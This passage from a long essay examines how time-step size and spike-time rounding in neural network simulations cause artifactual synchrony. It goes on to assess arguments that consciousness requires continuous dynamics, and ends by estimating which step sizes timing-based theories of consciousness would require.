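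If a program stores each spike time as a single number, precision also falls as the simulation runs, because more of the digits are needed for the time already elapsed. After an hour of simulated time, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ms apart. This is one reason Morrison and colleagues store the step number separately from the offset. They also prefer steps such as 1/8 ms to 0.1 ms, which has no exact binary form.

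So off-grid spikes still lie on a grid, but an extremely fine one. Two independent neurons that each fire 50 times a second would coincide by chance about every four seconds on a grid of 0.1 ms, but only about once in 1.3 million years on a grid of 10⁻¹⁴ ms. A grid this fine makes no practical difference to a theory in which coincidences between spikes matter.

Brains don't seem to need such precision either. Cessac and colleagues take 0.1 ms as a realistic limit to the precision of a biological spike time, but they store spike times in full because rounding errors can accumulate and cause artificial synchrony. The extra digits prevent neurons that crossed the threshold at slightly different times from getting the same spike time and the same reset, though they don't represent anything in the brain. This is a good reason to avoid a shared grid, but not to require spike times that are correct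 to the last digit. In a chaotic network, more digits would not preserve the exact sequence of spikes for long.

An exact simulation can also reproduce synchrony that comes from a simplification in the model. Suppose synapses act instantaneously, and two neurons are at 19.5 and 19.8 mV when the same spike raises both by 1 mV. Both cross the 20 mV threshold at the same instant and reset to the same voltage. If they keep receiving the same input, they will stay synchronized, as if a coarse grid had merged them. A better numerical method will not remove this synchrony, because it is part of the exact solution. Krishnan and colleagues note that neurons with exponential currents avoid this problem because their voltage never jumps when a spike arrives. The models that are easiest to simulate exactly are therefore not always the best ones for studying synchrony.

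### Neurons without a formula

A brain emulation would probably need neuron models with ion channels, whose equations have no explicit solution. These equations are also hard to solve with a fixed step because the voltage changes so abruptly during a spike. In *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation*, a Hodgkin-Huxley-type model of a neuron from the striatum produced an incorrect spike with a step of 0.05 ms. The spike began to take the right shape at 0.03 ms, and the simulations ultimately used 0.005 ms.

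Rounding affects Hodgkin-Huxley neurons differently because their equations contain no reset, and the ion channels bring the voltage back down. A grid therefore cannot give two neurons the same voltage by resetting them at the same grid point, as it does with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It can still round the times at which their spikes reach other neurons. Each spike is a pulse with a duration, so even an "exact" spike time depends partly on which moment the modeller chooses to count, such as when the voltage rises past a certain level.

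A simulator can adapt the time step to the activity of such neurons, taking short steps during a spike and long ones between spikes. If the whole network shared one step, every neuron would need steps as short as those of the most active neuron, so in 2005 Lytton and Hines gave each neuron its own variable step. But the program may already have advanced a neuron past a spike's arrival time, and it must then interpolate back to that time and restart the calculation.

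Another method divides the voltage into steps instead of time. Zheng, Tonnelier and Martinez (2008), in *Voltage-stepping schemes for the simulation of spiking neural networks*, split the range of voltages into small intervals and replace the neuron's curved response within each interval with a straight line. This temporarily turns the neuron into a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The program calculates when the voltage will leave the interval, then moves on to the next line. It automatically takes short time steps when the voltage changes quickly and none when the neuron is at rest. With intervals of size Δv, the error is proportional to Δv², or to Δv⁴ if the neuron has one variable and the lines are chosen well.

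Ion channels make this much harder because they add variables that also affect one another. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Morris-Lecar model, which has only two variables, the voltage and the state of the potassium channels, and they had to divide the plane of possible states into triangles. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have four variables, and dividing each into ten intervals would give 10,000 boxes to subdivide. A neuron with many branches, each with its own voltage and channels, would need far more.

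*Training event-based neural networks with exact gradients via Differentiable ODE Solving* (König, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) presents Eventax, a more general program that accepts any neuron defined by differential equations. A numerical solver advances the network until some neuron crosses its threshold between two solver steps. The program then searches for the crossing time, resets the neuron and delivers its spikes. König and colleagues describe these times as exact up to solver accuracy and numerical precision.

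The accuracy of the computed spike times depends on the solver. In their main tests, König and colleagues used the Euler method with a fixed step of 0.1 ms. For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron of the earlier examples, that method's voltage curve reaches the threshold at 20.27 ms instead of 20.37 ms. Even if a search locates the crossing on this curve to many decimal places, the spike will still be 0.1 ms early, which is as large as the greatest error from rounding to a 0.1 ms grid. This error would not merge the spike times of different neurons as a shared grid does, because the computed times still vary continuously with the neurons' states. A more accurate solver would reduce the error but require more computation.

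### Where event-driven simulation is used now

Much of the current work on precise spike times comes from machine learning. Training a spiking network requires calculating how a small change in a synapse would alter the result. On a time grid, a small change usually leaves a spike where it was or moves it by a whole step. Off-grid spike times shift smoothly, so the effect can be calculated directly. *Bullet Trains* (2026) uses an event-driven network whose off-grid spike times are accurate to machine precision. In its comparison, a simulation with a 1 ms step gave the wrong spike time at almost every synaptic strength.

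König and colleagues compared the main programs for this kind of training. Three widely applicable ones, SNNAX, Norse and snnTorch, use a time grid. Most of those that compute continuous spike times rely on explicit formulas, so they work only with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, though one also handles some quadratic ones. Eventax was built to remove this restriction. König and colleagues have used it for a neuron with several compartments, modelled on pyramidal cells in the human cortex, but its main tests were on small classification tasks, not large pieces of brain.

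Neuroscientists still use exact event-driven methods for simple neurons. The simulation in *Is the cortical dynamics ergodic?* (2025) calculates when each neuron would fire if no other neuron fired first, advances the whole network to the earliest of these times, and then repeats the calculation. This method made it possible to simulate large networks quickly and accurately.

Most simulations of whole brain areas still use a time grid. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, report that clock-driven programs dominate large-scale simulation because they are easier to write. Event-driven programs tend to need special hardware or cannot divide their work well among many processors. Dividing the work is difficult because a processor must not handle an event while an earlier one could still arrive from another processor.

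Some event-driven programs let the processors run ahead and undo their work if a spike from an earlier time arrives. Feng and colleagues adapted this idea to a program that advances in fixed time steps. Their program exchanges spikes in the background and makes all the processors wait for one another only once every several steps. If a spike arrives late, the program restores the affected neuron to its earlier state and recalculates the steps since then. If the neuron should not have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the spike it sent before. On a model of several areas of the marmoset brain, running on up to 174 computers, the program was up to 1.4 times as fast as the simulator it was based on and more than 22 times as fast as NEST.

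The rollbacks correct the order in which the program handles spikes, but they don't make the spike times more precise. The program still advances in fixed steps and labels each spike with a step number, so it has the same rounding errors as any other clock-driven simulation. The hybrid method of Morrison and colleagues shows that a clock can coordinate many processors without rounding spike times to its steps, but the method must still approximate neurons whose equations have no exact solution.

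## The view that no stepwise simulation has the dynamics consciousness needs

Some researchers hold that a conscious system must have physical states that change continuously, and that a digital computer lacks such states however well it calculates them. They consider artifactual synchrony a side issue, because a simulation without any timing errors would still lack these states.

Fekete and Edelman gave the most direct argument for this view in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012). Their test case is a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons.

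### What a simulation has to match

Fekete and Edelman argue against the idea that a machine's mental life, if it has any, depends only on its formal organisation (the pattern of its states and the transitions between them) and not on its material. They point out that matter is organised on many levels at once. One can describe the same computer as moving charges, switching transistors, bits in memory or variables in a program. Anyone who claims that it has the organisation of a brain has to say which level counts and why.

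They also require that the formal structure fit the physical machine well and that the machine itself determine the fit, because whether something has a mental life can't depend on an outside observer. So it isn't enough that a programmer meant certain numbers to stand for voltages.

A clock-driven simulation already has a problem with the first condition, because it matches the network only at the instants when it has just completed a step. In the equations for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron of the earlier examples, the voltage climbs from 19.89 mV at 20 ms to the threshold at 20.37 ms, resets, and climbs again to 1.41 mV by 21 ms. With a step of 1 ms, the program holds 19.89 mV while it calculates and then holds 0 mV, and nothing in the machine goes through the values in between. (The numerical examples are illustrations and don't come from Fekete and Edelman.)

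Shortening the step does not remove these gaps. Cutting it from 1 ms to 0.1 ms gives the machine ten times as many completed states per simulated millisecond, but also ten times as many gaps. If every step takes the same amount of work, memory still holds a completed state for the same fraction of the running time. The objection is about what the machine does between completed states, so proofs that errors shrink with the step don't address it.

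### States that the network never enters

During a gap, the processor changes the stored variables one after another. Suppose two copies of the example neuron, A and B, start together and receive the same input, so that their voltages should always be equal. On a single processor, the update from 20 to 21 ms could go like this:

| Operation | Stored voltage of A | Stored voltage of B |
|---|---|---|
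| Step to 20 ms complete | 19.89 mV | 19.89 mV |
| Advance A | 20.18 mV | 19.89 mV |
| Advance B | 20.18 mV | 20.18 mV |
| Reset A | 0 mV | 20.18 mV |
| Reset B, step to 21 ms complete | 0 mV | 0 mV |

The exact network never enters any of the three states in the middle, because its voltages cannot exceed 20 mV and A and B cannot differ.

Fekete and Edelman argue that such intermediate states change the shape of the state space, which contains every state the system can be in and has one dimension for each variable. The exact two-neuron network stays on the line where the two voltages are equal, but the machine leaves that line at every step. Larger networks have more of these intermediate states. A program that updated the 77,169 voltages of the cortical benchmark one at a time would pass through 77,168 of them between one completed state and the next. Parallel processors reduce that number,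 but some intermediate states remain unless all the variables change at once.

This is awkward for anyone who ties mental life to formal structure, because the shape of the state space is part of that structure. A programmer ignores the mixed states. But if only completed states count, Fekete and Edelman's second condition requires that something about the machine, not the programmer's intentions, single them out.

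The example also matters for theories of temporal binding. A and B fire at exactly the same moment in simulated time, but the machine resets A first, so for an instant of physical time A has just fired and B has not.

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, turns this difference into a choice between two postulates. The first, Chord, requires the ingredients of a unified experience to be present all at once, like the notes of a chord. The second, Arpeggio, requires only that they occur within a certain window of time, like the notes of a melody. If Chord is true, software on strictly sequential hardware cannot have any conscious content that needs two or more simultaneous contributors.

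Bennett cites evidence that consciousness depends on synchrony between brain rhythms and on how strongly brain areas influence one another, and that it disappears when these break down. But in such research neurons can count as synchronous without firing at exactly the same instant, so the evidence seems compatible with Arpeggio and a short window. Chord is also a weaker requirement than Fekete and Edelman's, since a digital chip could meet it without continuous dynamics by changing all the relevant variables on the same tick.

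### Two copies and two minds

Programmers can avoid overwriting a state before its successor is ready by keeping two copies of the network's variables. The program reads the old voltages from one copy, writes the new ones into the other, and then swaps their roles, so a complete state is always in memory.

Fekete and Edelman object that this would seem to produce two minds. When the new copy is complete, the machine holds two full states of the network, one a time step behind the other (0.1 ms of simulated time, for example). If holding such a state is enough for a mind, there are now two minds, with the same lag between them.

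How much this matters depends on what a mind is. If a mind is the whole course of the computation rather than a state in memory, the two copies would belong to one process and there would be no second mind. But the half-written copies would also belong to that process, which brings back the problem of the mixed states.

### Bits as voltages

Their remaining argument is that nothing intrinsic to the machine makes the bits voltages. The same 32 bits represent 20 in the usual format for decimal numbers and 1,101,004,800 when read as a whole number. The instructions that process the bits narrow down the possible readings, but the stored pattern doesn't by itself have the value 20 mV, or even 20.

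The physical difference between two patterns doesn't reflect the difference between the voltages they represent either. In the same format, the largest number below 16 differs from 16 by about a millionth, yet 24 of the 32 bits are different, whereas 20 and −20 differ by only one bit. In a real neuron, a small change in voltage is a small shift of charge across the membrane, and nobody has to interpret it.

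Fekete and Edelman conclude from these arguments that the computer corresponds to the network only partly at best, and that the simulation cannot have some essential properties of neuronal systems and of experience. They hold that machine consciousness, if it is possible at all, requires "time-continuous, open, analog dynamical systems". An analog system represents a quantity by another physical quantity, such as a charge, and an open system exchanges something with its surroundings.

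The arguments do not support all parts of this conclusion equally. The gaps between steps are a reason to require continuous time, and the arbitrary reading of the bits is a reason to require analog quantities. Neither is a reason to require an open system, so that requirement needs separate support. The conclusion also leaves room for computation in a broader sense. In 2020, Fekete and Edelman published a theory with Roy Moyal that they describe in the subtitle as a computational account of phenomenal consciousness.

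### A mind that a clock could pause

Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist who studies how brains tell time, reaches a similar conclusion in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter. He points out that one can easily pause a digital computer or change its clock speed. He then asks whether a simulated neural network that is claimed to be conscious would be frozen in one subjective state for a year if we slowed its clock to one cycle a year.

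*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that physical time plays no part in the standard theory of digital computation. The theory counts steps, however long each one takes. Existing simulations run at very different speeds. At the speeds they reached with the cortical benchmark, a simulated 40 Hz rhythm would have a physical frequency of 2 Hz on SpiNNaker and about 900 Hz on the Graphcore processors, though the simulated spike times could be the same.

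Buonomano compares consciousness to music, which exists only while it flows through time. He writes in The Transmitter that most theories of consciousness seem to implicitly assume continuous-time brain dynamics. His examples are global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious if the mind represents that state to itself. He also makes a point close to Fekete and Edelman's about mixed states. The order in which a computer updates variables within a time step depends on the processor's type and number of cores, so any conscious states would depend on the hardware even if the inputs and outputs stayed the same.

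Buonomano's exception is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's present state constrains its past and future states. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics*, he explains that the theory needs definite time steps, which a computer has and a brain does not. He counts this against the theory, not in favour of computers.

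The interview also describes a timing experiment in which Buonomano's laboratory kept slices of cortex alive in culture and made their neurons responsive to light. For about 24 hours, the researchers repeatedly gave each slice a train of red light lasting about 400 ms, with blue light at either the beginning or the end. Afterwards, red light alone tended to produce earlier activity in the slices that had received early blue light and later activity in the others. This is good evidence that small pieces of cortex can learn intervals without a body. But it does not show that experience depends on continuous time, and a stepwise simulation might learn the same intervals in simulated time.

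The thought experiment about the clock does not show that consciousness needs continuity either, because a system's pace does not depend on whether it is continuous. A digital chip with a step of 0.1 ms could keep exactly to real time, never pausing for longer than one step, and a continuous analog circuit could run a thousand times too fast. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* cites a proposal by O'Ritchie and Klein that correct physical timing is part of the computing task itself. That would rule out a computer whose clock has one cycle a year, but not every digital computer.

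Buonomano needs a further premise about experience to conclude that consciousness requires continuous time and not only real time. According to Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, he argues that conscious experience, and in particular the sense that time flows, requires continuous dynamics that discrete, pausable operations cannot support. He does not tie consciousness to living matter, and he leaves open whether artificial systems with continuous-time dynamics could be conscious.

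### Spikes and continuous fields

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru want to widen the idea of computation to cover what brains do, a position they call biological computationalism. Their paper *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* describes brain computation as hybrid because it combines discrete events with continuous processes, and each shapes the other. A spike, for example, is a discrete event, but it arises from continuously varying voltages, ion flows and chemical gradients, and it changes them in turn.

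One of their examples is neurons that do not spike. Such a neuron can receive spikes from many others and combine them into a graded voltage, which it passes on as a continuous signal. Research from the 1990s found that graded signals can carry more bits per second than spike trains.

Electric fields are another example. The combined activity of many neurons produces a field in the surrounding tissue, which affects other neurons without any synapse between them. The field changes how easily a neuron fires, even if it doesn't make the neuron fire, and can help to synchronise a population, so it could matter to a timing-based theory. The spiking models in the earlier examples leave out these effects because their neurons affect one another only through synapses.

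Adding fields to a model's equations would not satisfy Milinkovic and Aru, because their requirement applies to the machine that runs the model. The equations of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron already describe a hybrid system, combining continuous change with discrete spikes, but that does not meet the requirement either. Milinkovic says that computational time is physical time in a brain, while a digital system only approximates continuity. Their formula for this is "the substrate is the algorithm", as quoted in Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*.

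Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* describes other properties it considers important besides hybrid computation. It says that the brain has no clean boundary between software and hardware, because processes from ion channels to whole-brain activity all affect one another, and that the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it computes. The article allows that a machine made of non-biological materials might be conscious if it had the right kind of organisation. Milinkovic calls the criteria necessary at best, and not sufficient.

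Their empirical support mostly concerns how brain activity at different scales is connected. Milinkovic and colleagues measured how closely large-scale brain activity depends on activity at smaller scales. This dependence was higher in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. But it was also low in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so it is not a straightforward marker of consciousness. The study did not test whether the underlying processes have to be continuous.

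Milinkovic and Aru appeal to features of experience such as its unity and its coherence over time. Dror and colleagues, too, find that this does not fully establish why hybrid dynamics should be part of what consciousness is, and not just a feature of how biology happens to produce it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also emphasises continuity. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes his view that the brain reduces its prediction errors through a continuous dynamical process that is probably inseparable from its material basis. Seth closely links this process to the body's self-regulation, so on his view a continuous machine that was not alive might still lack something essential.

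### Continuity in time, in value and in the machine

These authors do not all require the same kind of continuity. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) distinguishes continuity over time, over space and in magnitude. The electric fields that Milinkovic and Aru describe are continuous in space as well as time. For simulations, it also matters whether the continuity belongs to the model or to the machine that runs it.

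*Continuity in time* means that a system's state evolves through every moment instead of in steps. *Continuity in value* means that a quantity such as a voltage can take any value within a range. A system can have one without the other. For example, a circuit that stores arbitrary amounts of charge but updates them on a clock is continuous in value and stepped in time.

*Continuity in the physical machine* means that the machine's own working states are continuous, not only the equations it solves. The transistors in a digital chip also have voltages that change continuously, but the chip has no continuous quantity that does the job of the neuron's voltage. When a stored number goes from 19.89 to 20.18, some transistors switch, and their voltages on the way do not correspond to anything in the neuron. This is why the choice of level is so important to Fekete and Edelman.

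| | In time | In value | In the physical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fekete and Edelman | required | required | required |
| Buonomano | required | not part of the argument | required |
| Milinkovic and Aru | required, alongside discrete events | required, alongside discrete signals | required |
| Bennett | not required | not required | Chord requires simultaneous states, not continuous ones |

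All but Bennett require continuity in the machine, so a more accurate model cannot satisfy them. Not everyone accepts such requirements. David Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, for example, implies that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness.

There is also an argument from chaos for continuity in value. A digital computer rounds numbers, so it cannot follow a chaotic system exactly for long. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Highfield (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt that such a machine can reproduce a mind.

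A simple chaotic rule shows how badly finite precision can fail. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part of the result, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the exact sequence cycles through 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 forever. In standard 64-bit binary arithmetic, the sequence reaches 0 after 54 doublings and stays there, because each doubling shifts the stored digits one place to the left until none remain. Chaotic spiking networks do not normally die out like this, and the argument from finite precision is about whether a simulation follows the right path. It does not by itself show that the machine must be continuous, which Fekete and Edelman, Buonomano, and Milinkovic and Aru all claim.

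### Why event-driven simulation does not escape

An event-driven program does not have the continuous change that this view requires, because it holds the network's states only at events. Its spikes are not confined to a time grid, which would be enough for practical purposes, at least in simulated time, if continuity meant only that a spike can occur at any moment.

After the example neuron resets, the program stores a voltage of 0 mV and lists the next spike at 20.37 ms. In the equations, the voltage passes 10 mV after 5.7 ms, but if no other spike arrives, the program never stores that value because it doesn't update the neuron again until the neuron spikes. A clock-driven program with a step of 0.1 ms would have stored about 200 voltages before the spike. The event-driven program has a formula that gives the voltage at any moment, but having the formula doesn't mean that a physical quantity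 in the computer changes as the formula describes.

Event-driven simulation may be even worse than clock-driven simulation by Fekete and Edelman's standard. A clock-driven program at least holds a state of the whole network at the end of each step. In an event-driven program, each neuron's stored state dates from its own last event. If neuron A last received a spike at 18.2 ms and neuron B at 19.6 ms, the program stores voltages from two different times, and the network may never have been in that combined state.

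The program's physical timing is uneven as well. If 128 neurons fire together and each excites all 128, the program has to process 16,384 arrivals with the same simulated time. A single processor handles them one after another, so one instant of perfect synchrony in the model takes a long sequence of operations. Hybrid methods have the same problem, since they also hold states only at events and clock ticks.

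A machine that met all three requirements would need a physical quantity that changes as the neuron's voltage does. For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, this could be the voltage of a capacitor that charges while leaking through a resistor, because that circuit obeys the same equation between spikes. Milinkovic suggests neuromorphic, fluidic or field-based hardware as possible routes to a conscious machine. But the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 simulated the fruit fly's brain in time steps, so Fekete and Edelman's objection to the gaps between steps would apply to it too.

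## What step size timing-based theories would demand

A theory that requires continuity rules out every step size, but one that requires only the right timing would allow a sufficiently short step. No timing-based theory appears to specify how short. Crick and Koch give a frequency range and write that the phases of the relevant neurons must be synchronized, but they don't specify how closely. Tononi (2004) lists the time requirements on neural interactions among the facts that integrated information theory can explain, but these requirements concern brains, not a simulator's clock.

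In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) assume 1,000 steps per second (1 ms each) for a spiking network and 10,000 (0.1 ms each) for a model that includes the electrical properties of each part of a neuron. They use these figures only to estimate, to the nearest power of ten, how much computing power an emulation would need, and the workshop behind the document set aside the philosophy of mind. Elsewhere they say that the step must be short enough not to disrupt timing patterns, or the program must keep track of spike times within the step. This condition seems right, but it doesn't specify which patterns matter or how much disruption is too much.

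More recent work has not filled the gap. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call the step a free parameter that modellers often choose by rule of thumb, and warn that too long a step can synchronize neurons artificially. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, do not address consciousness, and report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating an emulation. The theorists have not stated required step sizes, so those below are inferred from the time windows and measures in the theories' papers.

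A time step has to meet two criteria. Under the *resolution criterion*, the step must be fine enough to represent the phase or coincidence window used in the theory. Under the *dynamical criterion*, the simulated network must synchronize if and only if the exact network does.

*Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks* points out that experimenters, like simulators, align the spikes of different neurons on a common time grid when they plot them. Sorting a recording into 1 ms bins loses some detail but can't change the brain activity that was recorded. A simulator rounds spikes while the network is running, and the rounded spikes determine what the network does next. The resolution criterion would therefore be enough for a recording, but a simulation also has to meet the dynamical criterion.

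### Phase, delay and coincidence

At frequency f, a step of length h covers 360° · f · h of a cycle. A 40 Hz rhythm has a cycle of 25 ms, so a step of 1 ms covers 14.4° and a step of 0.1 ms covers 1.44°. Crick and Koch note that the "40 Hz" oscillations can vary in frequency between 35 and 75 Hz. At 75 Hz, a 1 ms step covers 27°, almost twice as much as at 40 Hz.

| Step | Phase at 35 Hz | Phase at 40 Hz | Phase at 75 Hz | Average delay over ten synapses | The same delay as 40 Hz phase |
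|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 12.6° | 14.4° | 27° | 5 ms | 72° |
| 0.1 ms | 1.26° | 1.44° | 2.7° | 0.5 ms | 7.2° |
| 1/32 ms | 0.39° | 0.45° | 0.84° | 0.16 ms | 2.25° |
| 0.005 ms | 0.06° | 0.07° | 0.14° | 0.025 ms | 0.36° |

Rounding individual spike times barely weakens a rhythm. Vector strength, a common measure of phase-locking, is 1 if all spikes come at the same phase and 0 if they are spread evenly over the cycle. Spreading perfectly locked spikes evenly over a whole millisecond would lower it only to 0.997 at 40 Hz and 0.991 at 75 Hz.

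Delays are more serious because they add up. Rounding each spike up to the next grid point makes it late by half a step on average. Over ten synapses in a row, a 1 ms step therefore adds an average of 5 ms, which at 40 Hz is 72°, or a fifth of a cycle. A 0.1 ms step adds 0.5 ms, or 7.2°.

A modeller can correct for this by making every synaptic delay half a step shorter. This removes the average error but not the scatter. If the ten rounding errors are independent, their total still has a standard deviation of 0.9 ms (13°) for a step of 1 ms, and 0.09 ms (1.3°) for a step of 0.1 ms. The shortened delays must also be whole numbers of steps. With a 1 ms step, the correction works for a delay of 1.5 ms, which becomes 1 ms, but not for a delay of 2 ms, which becomes 1.5 ms.

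Binding may involve fewer than ten synapses. Crick and Koch cite a mathematical analysis in which oscillating neurons synchronize much faster through a shared central feedback unit than through long chains of interactions. They suggest that the brain therefore synchronizes neurons through as few links as possible. If a central unit such as the thalamus drives two cortical areas through two synapses each, the time step adds the same delay to both on average, so their average relative phase does not change. If it reaches one area through two synapses and the other through five, a 1 ms step shifts their relative timing by 1.5 ms, or 21.6°, while a 0.1 ms step shifts it by 2.2°.

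Delays inside a feedback loop can change the frequency as well. Suppose excitatory neurons trigger inhibitory neurons, which silence the excitatory neurons until the next cycle, and the whole loop takes 25 ms. With a 1 ms step, rounding twice per cycle adds 1 ms. If nothing else changes, the rhythm slows from 40 Hz to 38.5 Hz. That is still within the gamma range, so the emulation would still meet the requirement of a theory that requires only gamma.

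For theories based on coincidence instead of phase, the time step also affects which spikes count as coincident. Suppose two spikes coincide if they are no more than 3 ms apart. In continuous time, the second spike can fall anywhere in a 6 ms window around the first. On a 1 ms grid, it can fall on any of seven points, from 3 ms before to 3 ms after, which together represent 7 ms of continuous time. Two independent neurons would therefore seem to coincide a sixth more often than they should. With a 0.1 ms step, the excess is under 2%.

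A 0.1 ms step easily meets the resolution criterion for theories based on gamma phase or on windows of a few milliseconds. A 1 ms step is usable for short pathways but doubtful for long ones.

### Why the time window does not settle the step

The resolution criterion does not account for rounding errors that carry over from one spike to the next. In a running network, the timing of each spike depends on the rounded time of the last one, so errors can build up even within the short time a conscious perception takes.

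Crick and Koch suggest that becoming aware of something simple takes roughly 50 to 250 ms, which is two to ten cycles at 40 Hz. If two unconnected neurons with steady input start together and fire every 24.12 and 24.88 ms, they should be 7.6 ms apart after ten cycles, almost a third of a cycle. With a 1 ms step, both fire every 25 ms and stay synchronized. If their periods are instead 24.98 and 25.02 ms, they should be 0.4 ms apart after ten cycles, but a 1 ms step changes the periods to 25 and 26 ms, and the gap grows to 10 ms. In both cases, the phase error grows from the 14.4° given in the table to more than 100°. With a 0.1 ms step, the gaps are 7 ms and 1 ms, so each is wrong by 0.6 ms, or about 9°.

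Coupling between neurons can make the required step even shorter. In the 128-neuron network of Morrison and colleagues, a step of 1/32 ms gave the wrong synchrony, even though it covers less than half a degree of a 40 Hz cycle. The network needed spike times accurate to 0.01 ms, which corresponds to 0.14°. A noisy network might behave properly at a much longer step, since noise breaks up the artificial locking. The two networks could therefore need different steps under the same theory and time window.

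Testing the neurons one at a time does not reveal the problem either. In *Reproducing Polychronization*, an isolated neuron with constant input fired 6.83 times a second under the original method and 7.13 times a second with a step of 0.1 ms, so the original was about 4% too slow. The full network had a much larger error in the opposite direction, with a main rhythm of about 40 Hz under the original method and 25 Hz in the finest version.

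Sandberg and Bostrom propose a softer form of emulation, in which a model's error only has to be smaller than the noise in the system it copies. The result would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. This standard is sensible for many purposes, but synchrony also depends on how errors are related across neurons. Noise that is independent in each neuron moves their spikes apart as often as together, while a time grid moves all of them to the same set of times. An error of 0.1 ms from the grid can therefore affect the network differently from an error of 0.1 ms from noise.

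The dynamical criterion is stricter than the resolution criterion. A step too long to represent a theory's window will usually fail both, but a step that represents the window very finely can still fail the dynamical criterion. No formula converts the window's length into a safe step. For networks that synchronize strongly, the step may have to be a hundred times shorter than the window.

### Gamma-band binding

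The evidence Crick and Koch cite for binding includes pairs of neurons in cat visual cortex with no measurable phase shift between them. These pairs may still have had a phase shift too small for the experimenters to detect. If the standard is the later claim of millisecond precision, a 0.1 ms step divides the one-millisecond window into ten parts and meets the resolution criterion.

The dynamical criterion requires a decision about what to measure. A 40 Hz peak in the network's activity, though the obvious choice, is a poor one because a simulation can produce a peak that the network's equations do not. Anyone who took a gamma peak as a sign of awareness would have been misled by the spurious one in *Reproducing Polychronization*.

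A spurious peak can also lead to the opposite mistake. In the experiment with cats, the contrast between the correlations for one moving bar and for two suggested binding. If a network's exact equations reproduce this contrast, but a coarse time grid makes all the visual neurons fire in a single artificial 40 Hz rhythm, the correlation will be high in both cases and the contrast will disappear. A gamma theorist would then conclude that the network cannot tell one object from two, although it can under the exact equations.

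An integration error could also hide real gamma simply by shifting it out of the range the theorist is examining. The original method raised the peak frequency in Izhikevich's network by about half. The same proportional increase would move a true 55 Hz rhythm to about 81 Hz, above that range.

The better measure is therefore how much more synchronous neurons are when they respond to one object than when they respond to several. To measure this contrast, the modeller has to pool many neurons or repeat the stimulus many times. In the 0.1 ms version of Izhikevich's network, neurons fired 2.84 times a second on average, so a typical neuron fires less than once in 250 ms. That is too few spikes to measure a reliable correlation between any two such neurons in the time of a single perception.

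Some versions of the theory also require synchrony to end. *Rhythms of Consciousness* (Doesburg, Green and colleagues, 2009) proposes that each moment of perception consists of brain regions that synchronize briefly in the gamma band, and that these groups break up and re-form in time with the slower theta rhythm, at around 4 to 8 Hz. Even a 1 ms step covers less than 3° of a theta cycle, so it is fine enough to resolve this rhythm. But resetting neurons on a shared time grid can lock similar ones together for as long as their input stays the same. A simulation could then form the right groups but fail to dissolve them. On this proposal, it would go wrong from the second moment of perception, and average synchrony over the whole run might not reveal the error.

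### The dynamic core

Tononi and Edelman's hypothesis concerns a longer time scale. In his abstract in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi emphasises that a person can access any one of countless conscious states "in a fraction of a second". A quarter of a second contains 250 steps of 1 ms, so even a coarse step would be short enough if resolution were all that mattered.

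The same abstract mentions measures of functional clustering and of complexity. Functional clustering concerns whether a group of neurons interacts more strongly within itself than with the rest of the brain. A time grid could make unconnected neurons fire together, which would look like interaction and could shift the apparent border of the core to include them.

Neural complexity takes more explaining. To compute it for a network X of n neurons, one picks a subset of k neurons and works out the mutual information between the subset and all the others, which is how much the state of one part reveals about the state of the other. One averages this over all subsets of size k, and then adds up the averages for every size from one neuron to half the network:

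C_N = Σ ⟨MI(X_k ; X − X_k)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

A small example with eight neurons, each firing in a given time bin with probability one half, shows how artifactual synchrony affects this number.

| How the neurons fire | Neural complexity |
|---|---|
| all eight independently | 0 bits |
| in four independent pairs, with both members of a pair always together | 7.1 bits |
| all eight always together | 4 bits |

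If a grid merges all four independent pairs in the exact network, complexity falls from 7.1 to 4 bits, and the network seems less like a dynamic core than it should. Complexity rises from 0 to 7.1 bits if the exact network's neurons are independent and the grid locks them in pairs. The artifact can therefore count for or against consciousness on this hypothesis too, depending on how the exact network behaves.

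The method used to estimate complexity can reverse the result. Eight neurons have only 256 joint patterns in a time bin, but twenty have more than a million, too many to count in a short run. A common shortcut is to treat the activity as normally distributed and use only the correlations between neurons. For two neurons with correlation ρ, the mutual information is then −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. That gives 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9, 2.8 bits at 0.99 and 4.5 bits at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. But two neurons that each either spike or stay silent in a time bin can share at most one bit. A modeller who used the shortcut on a network in artificial lockstep could therefore find very high complexity when the hypothesis implies that the network's repertoire of states has collapsed.

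The dynamic core hypothesis allows a long time window, but this does not mean it allows a long time step. Whether a long step is acceptable depends on whether rounding spike times to it changes the statistical relations between neurons, which varies from network to network.

### What modellers of synchrony do

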